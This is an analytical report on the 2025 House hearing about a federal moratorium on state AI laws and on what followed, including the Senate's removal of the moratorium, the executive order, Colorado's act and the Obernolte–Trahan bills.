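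Bhargava agreed with much of this. He said that immigrants or their children had founded 46 percent of Fortune 500 companies, and that Europe's fragmented markets and 24 official languages made it hard to build a large company there. He still thought too much regulation was one of the causes. The news report *Congress begins considering first federal AI regulations* (Gross, 2025) credits Bhargava with saying that Europe had not pursued business-friendly policies like America's, but in the transcript Trahan makes that comparison.

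Even Heather cited evidence of more than one cause. In his spoken testimony, he said that Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, traced the problem to burdensome regulation in a 2024 report on European competitiveness. In his written statement, he said Draghi also blamed a lack of investment capacity. No one at the hearing tried to separate the two effects, which would be difficult. Regulation probably hurt Europe's technology companies, but the witnesses presented no evidence of how much.

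Kak questioned why they were discussing Europe at all, because she thought European law and American state laws had "nothing in common". That was an overstatement, since Colorado's act and the EU's both require annual impact assessments, as Heather pointed out. But one shared requirement doesn't make the laws equally burdensome, and a company can't work out the cost of complying with the AI Act from a state law against deepfakes.

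States Newsroom reports that Heather also said the EU had passed its law partly to avoid the kind of patchwork forming in the United States. This is a sound argument for a single national law but a weaker one for the moratorium, which came with no common rules.

Heather had no good data on what conflicting state laws would cost, but some estimates existed. Thierer's footnotes cite work by Will Rinehart on how much AI legislation might cost in the United States, though Thierer gave the subcommittee no figure from it. The Chamber was still relying on an opinion survey in June 2026, when Durbin (2026) testified on its behalf that 65 percent of small businesses were concerned that fragmented rules would drive up litigation and compliance costs. Their concern may be justified, but the survey doesn't show how much they have actually paid.

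### The lead over China

Fulcher asked Bhargava whether the United States was still ahead of China in AI, and Bhargava said it was, but narrowly. He said many Chinese models were "85 to 90 percent" of the way to the best American ones, and that China had about two leading laboratories to America's four or five. He did not say what the percentage measured, and without that the figure means little, because a model can score 90 percent as high as another on an easy test and completely fail a harder task that the other can do.

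Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, which Heather cited for other figures, has a more precise comparison, based on a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The top American model led the top Chinese model by about 9 percent in January 2024 and by less than 2 percent in February 2025. On that measure, Bhargava understated how close China was. But votes on short answers can miss differences in long or difficult work, and his broader description of a small American lead was reasonable.

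Heather instead stressed private investment in AI, which in 2024 was $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. This comparison leaves out government money, and Heather told Oregon's Cliff Bentz that China relies largely on public funding. He also warned that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released a model in January 2025 that rivalled many of the best. If China could come that close with so much less private investment, such totals are a poor guide to who is ahead.

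At the end of 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the strongest American ones. That is a meaningful American lead by Bhargava's standard, since he told Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, that a company even a few months behind was a long way behind.

A close race makes delays more harmful, but it doesn't show that state AI laws cause them. Bhargava attributed America's advantage to startups, universities and immigration. Harshbarger noted that China had issued rules on generative AI in 2023, exempting organisations that research or use the technology without offering it to the public. China had therefore narrowed the gap while regulating AI products, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the country with the fewest rules will win. Its research exemption is arguably a more useful lesson for Congress, since it shows one way to regulate products without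 restricting early development.

### Laws from the 1990s

Bhargava argued that Congress had solved this problem before. In his written statement, he says that states responded to the World Wide Web with a patchwork of laws on privacy and fraud, until the Telecommunications Act of 1996 created the national framework that let the internet grow. When he read the passage aloud, he said "various issues" instead of "privacy and fraud".

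The change was wise, because the 1996 act did not create a national framework for either subject. It dealt mostly with telephone, cable and broadcasting companies. It stopped states and cities from keeping new competitors out of the telephone business but left states the power to protect telephone customers. Its most important provision for the internet was Section 230, which protects websites from most liability for what their users post and overrides conflicting state laws. States could still enforce their fraud laws against online businesses, and Congress left general consumer privacy unsettled.

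Congress had still not passed a national privacy law by the hearing, and Joyce was leading a working group on the subject. Thirteen months later, Durbin asked the subcommittee to pass one. Bhargava also did not name any state internet law that the 1996 act had displaced.

Section 230 supports a narrower version of his argument. It gave young internet companies a clear national rule on one question, and many people credit it with helping them grow. But Darren Soto, a Florida Democrat, said it had made sense when the internet was very new, and used it as an example of what happens when Congress fails to revisit a law. A federal AI framework could go out of date in the same way, and would be harder to correct if the states had lost the power to act.

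Thierer's precedent, the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, was closer to the moratorium. It temporarily barred state and local governments from imposing new taxes on internet access, and from taxing online commerce more than once or more heavily than other commerce. Congress did not replace those taxes with a national one, so the act is a counterexample to the claim that Congress never restrains the states without setting a rule of its own.

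The ban on taxing internet access was much narrower than the AI proposal, though. The original ban lasted three years, compared with ten for the AI moratorium. States could still collect ordinary sales taxes on goods bought online, and those that already taxed internet access could continue. The risks were also different, because states can make up lost tax revenue in other ways, while blocking them from enforcing a safety rule may leave people exposed to injuries that no later law can undo.

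Congress also kept extending the tax ban past its first deadline and made it permanent in 2016, as Thierer notes in his written statement. Obernolte's hope for a short AI moratorium was therefore optimistic, since the companies that benefit from a ban have a strong incentive to lobby for its renewal.

In his written statement, Thierer cites a second precedent, the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004, which he says kept regulators from hamstringing the new business of private human spaceflight. That law restricted a federal agency's power to set safety rules for passengers, so it is of little help in deciding whether Congress should restrain the states. It also required companies to warn passengers of the risks and get their written consent before launch, a choice that the people in Arkansas who lost hours of home care did not have.

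## What Congress, the White House and the states did next

The House passed the moratorium on 22 May 2025, and the bill went to the Senate, where the Byrd Rule applied. The moratorium was dropped less than six weeks after the House vote.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium to get past that rule. The House version banned states from enforcing their AI laws. Cruz instead offered states a share of $500 million in new federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure if they stopped enforcing those laws. This looked much more like a budget measure, and the parliamentarian allowed it. It was also a weaker ban, since a rich state like California could have refused the money and kept its laws. Cantwell argued that the drafting also put states' existing broadband grants at risk.

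Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's law against AI copies of musicians' voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on people's names and likenesses. But exempted laws still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and a technology company could have used that phrase to challenge almost any of them. Blackburn dropped the deal a day later. She said Congress should not block the states until it had passed its own laws on children's online safety and privacy. Schrier had made essentially the same objection at the hearing.

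Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, thinks the vote ended the effort's momentum in Congress. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted for removal once he had lost Blackburn's support. Still, many Republicans did object, including 17 governors who had written to congressional leaders in defence of state laws.

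### The defence bill and the White House

Republican leaders tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Early in December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the bill was not the best place for preemption. The White House had pressed hard to include a moratorium, according to PYMNTS's *State AI Moratorium Dropped From Defense Authorization Bill* (2025). Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes both failures to the same mistake, seeking preemption without a meaningful federal standard. That seems right, though both bills also had ordinary procedural problems.

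President Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also told the Department of Commerce to identify state AI laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the task force would still have to persuade a court that a law was unconstitutional or conflicted with an existing federal law.

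On 20 March 2026 the White House turned back to Congress, publishing a legislative framework that asked for a law to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", wording close to the phrase that had caused trouble in the Senate. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) stresses that the framework is only a blueprint, that state laws stay in force until Congress acts, and that the administration advised against creating a new AI regulator. According to the law firm Proskauer (2026), the White House wanted Congress to turn the framework into law by the end of the year.

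### Colorado's AI act

Colorado's experience is a useful test of the claims both sides made at the hearing. Its 2024 act covered AI systems that make, or substantially influence, important decisions about people, such as whether to hire, insure or lend to them. Developers and the businesses using these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The businesses also had to assess each system's impact every year, tell people when they were using it, and give anyone who received an unfavorable decision an explanation and a chance to appeal.

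The act spared businesses with fewer than 50 employees some of these duties, provided they did not train the system on their own data. This partly addressed Bhargava's concern about small companies. But the exemption covered only businesses that use AI, so a startup that built and sold a hiring tool still had all of a developer's duties.

Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. His support for a federal moratorium, which Thierer quoted at the hearing, was consistent with those early reservations. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the start date from February to June 2026. In his December order, Trump singled out the act, arguing that its ban on algorithmic discrimination could force AI models to give false answers. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the act, and the Justice Department intervened against the state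 in April 2026.

Colorado has since replaced the 2024 act, but companies have had to wait for the details. Proskauer reports that the state's attorney general proposed rules on 11 August 2026 to "clarify and implement" the Colorado AI Act, more than two years after Polis signed the original.

A company that began preparing in 2024 has therefore had to deal with a postponement, a federal lawsuit and a new law. This is good evidence for Bhargava's view that uncertainty is costly, and better than anything he offered at the hearing. However, the federal government caused some of that uncertainty. Colorado's politicians had also started to reconsider the act long before the Justice Department got involved, which weakens the argument that only Congress can correct a state that goes too far.

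### A joint bill from Obernolte and Trahan

At the hearing, Obernolte and Trahan had disagreed about whether a ban on state laws would hasten a federal one. A year later, on 4 June 2026, there was still no ban, and they jointly released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft, to get comments before formally introducing it. Days earlier, Trump had signed an order inviting developers to submit their most advanced models for a voluntary 30-day review. In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), the two sponsors welcomed the order but asked for a clear national framework in law.

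The draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. States could still have regulated how people and companies use AI, and they could have kept their generally applicable laws and ordinary product liability claims. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and let licensed private organisations check their work.

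These duties came largely from the states. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, explains that the draft would turn California's, New York's and Illinois's safety laws for frontier models into national standards. The governors of California and New York signed their states' laws in the second half of 2025, after the Senate removed the moratorium. If the House's version had become law, those two states could not have enforced their safety laws, and Congress would have had much less experience to draw on.

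Some of the draft also resembles what Bhargava had asked for, but there is no evidence that he influenced it. The sponsors' summaries don't mention him or General Catalyst, and model cards and outside audits were familiar ideas well before he testified.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July the same members introduced a narrower bill focused on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they had developed as part of the larger draft. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

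The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and those in the higher tiers must also do everything required of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | One with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a risk plan; hire an independent auditor every year; register with the government |
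| Very large frontier developer | One with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years | Hire a licensed organisation to assess, at least every six months, whether its safeguards are adequate |

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on new findings. Violating an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and anyone who violated one wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

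The bill's preemption clause is much narrower than the draft's, but it has no end date. States could not impose their own rules on developers about disclosing catastrophic risks, auditing how companies manage those risks, or reporting safety incidents. They could still regulate the use of AI, protect children and set rules for their own agencies. Utah's chatbot disclosure rule and most of a law like Colorado's would survive.

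The drafting has two problems. The clause covers state rules that impose "new substantive obligations", so a state could argue that its existing rules aren't covered. The sponsors surely didn't intend that, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) names the three existing state laws as targets. The clause also protects every AI developer, while the federal duties begin only at 10²⁶ operations. Smaller developers would therefore have no federal duty to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, and states could not impose one.

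### How close the bills come to Bhargava's requests

The report developers would publish with each new model resembles a model card, a term the sponsors use in their summary of the bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would cover the model's intended uses, restrictions and supported languages, and the results of any catastrophic-risk assessment. Of the four areas Bhargava had listed for Lee, the report would address testing and possible harm, at least for catastrophic risks, but developers would not have to give a general account of where the training data came from.

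California already requires developers of any size to provide such an account in summary form. Trahan's office said the June draft would preempt that law, partly to spare startups. Bhargava wanted developers to explain their data but also wanted lighter burdens on small companies, and those aims conflict here. The FRONTIER Act would probably leave the California law in place, since that law isn't about catastrophic risk.

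The bill's audit rules go well beyond his written statement, which recommended audits only as a best practice. The bill would require large developers to be audited every year, though the audit would mainly check whether a company had followed its own plan. Only the very large developers would need an outsider to judge whether the plan was good enough. The bill also forbids the auditor and the developer to have a financial interest in each other, so General Catalyst could not audit Anthropic, however thorough its pre-investment review.

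Bhargava had also wanted the government to have enough expert staff to evaluate what companies submit. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models, compared with about $15 million at the time. It would also have let the office pay technical experts more than the normal government scale. The FRONTIER Act has no comparable section on funding or pay, although it gives a new under secretary a great deal to review.

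The size tiers seem to suit startups well, because few of them will ever train a model with 10²⁶ operations. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model for a particular purpose, creates some uncertainty. The bill counts the original training run along with any later modification, so a startup that adapts someone else's very large model might have to ask a lawyer whether it has become a frontier developer.

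The fixed computing threshold could also prove too high. Bhargava had advised Congress to avoid technical details that would soon be out of date. The bill lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it, so if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

Neither bill would create the single set of rules that Bhargava wanted for small companies. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) points out that most companies that use AI would have no duties under the June draft. The same is true of the FRONTIER Act. A healthcare startup would gain little from either bill, since states could still regulate how hospitals and insurers use its product. Large model developers have the most to gain from uniform rules, because they would otherwise face separate safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

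### Objections from both sides

Safety groups objected mainly to preemption. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). He said the June draft would turn the existing floor of state protections into a federal ceiling. Kak had argued at the 2025 hearing that Congress should treat state laws as a floor. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts.

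Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the FRONTIER Act's narrower clause would preempt state laws immediately and never expire, while the market for licensed safety assessors would take years to develop. The bill's deadlines support this complaint. Large developers would have a year after enactment to publish their risk plans, and the very large ones would not need an assessor until at least a year after the government had licensed the first assessor. States would lose their rules in the meantime, which is the problem Democrats raised in 2025, though the bill would affect a much smaller range of laws.

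The assessors may also lack independence. Each developer would choose its own assessor, and the bill would protect assessors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, responds that assessors would compete to improve their methods and that the government could revoke their licences. Losing a licence is a serious threat, but it would help only if officials noticed bad work before a disaster.

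Industry critics thought the draft's duties were too heavy. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and the data developers would have to share. The White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). House Democrats' commission on AI found the draft inadequate. The draft had opponents on both sides, and many observers expected it to fail, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026).

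By the autumn the sponsors had made little visible progress. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee, which had approved the moratorium 16 months earlier. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. That left Congress little time to meet the White House's deadline.

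### General Catalyst and Anthropic after the hearing

General Catalyst continued to take part in the debate through its policy institute, which published the August 2025 article praising sandboxes and answered a White House request for ideas on AI regulatory reform. The White House had asked which federal rules were holding AI back, whereas the hearing had focused mainly on state laws.

The institute also studied the technical standards that support the EU's AI Act. The standards matter to small companies because the act sets only general requirements. A company that follows the official standards can presume it meets the requirements they cover. Clear standards could therefore reduce the legal uncertainty Bhargava had complained about, and late or vague ones could increase it.

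Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, one of General Catalyst's best-known investments, went much further. He has called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the leading AI companies. He also wanted the government to have the power to block risky training. He opposed a general pause, but suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

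Amodei's proposal goes far beyond the "minimalistic" disclosure that Bhargava had accepted. It also goes further than the FRONTIER Act, under which the government could stop a company's work only when a catastrophic risk was imminent. Investors don't have to agree with every company they back, so Amodei's proposal is not evidence that General Catalyst had changed its position.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was using regulation to protect itself from competitors. Bhargava's argument about compliance costs partly supports the charge, since Anthropic could afford to meet requirements that a new rival might not. But Amodei aimed his proposal at the leading developers, and a delay before using a much stronger model would also slow Anthropic's research.
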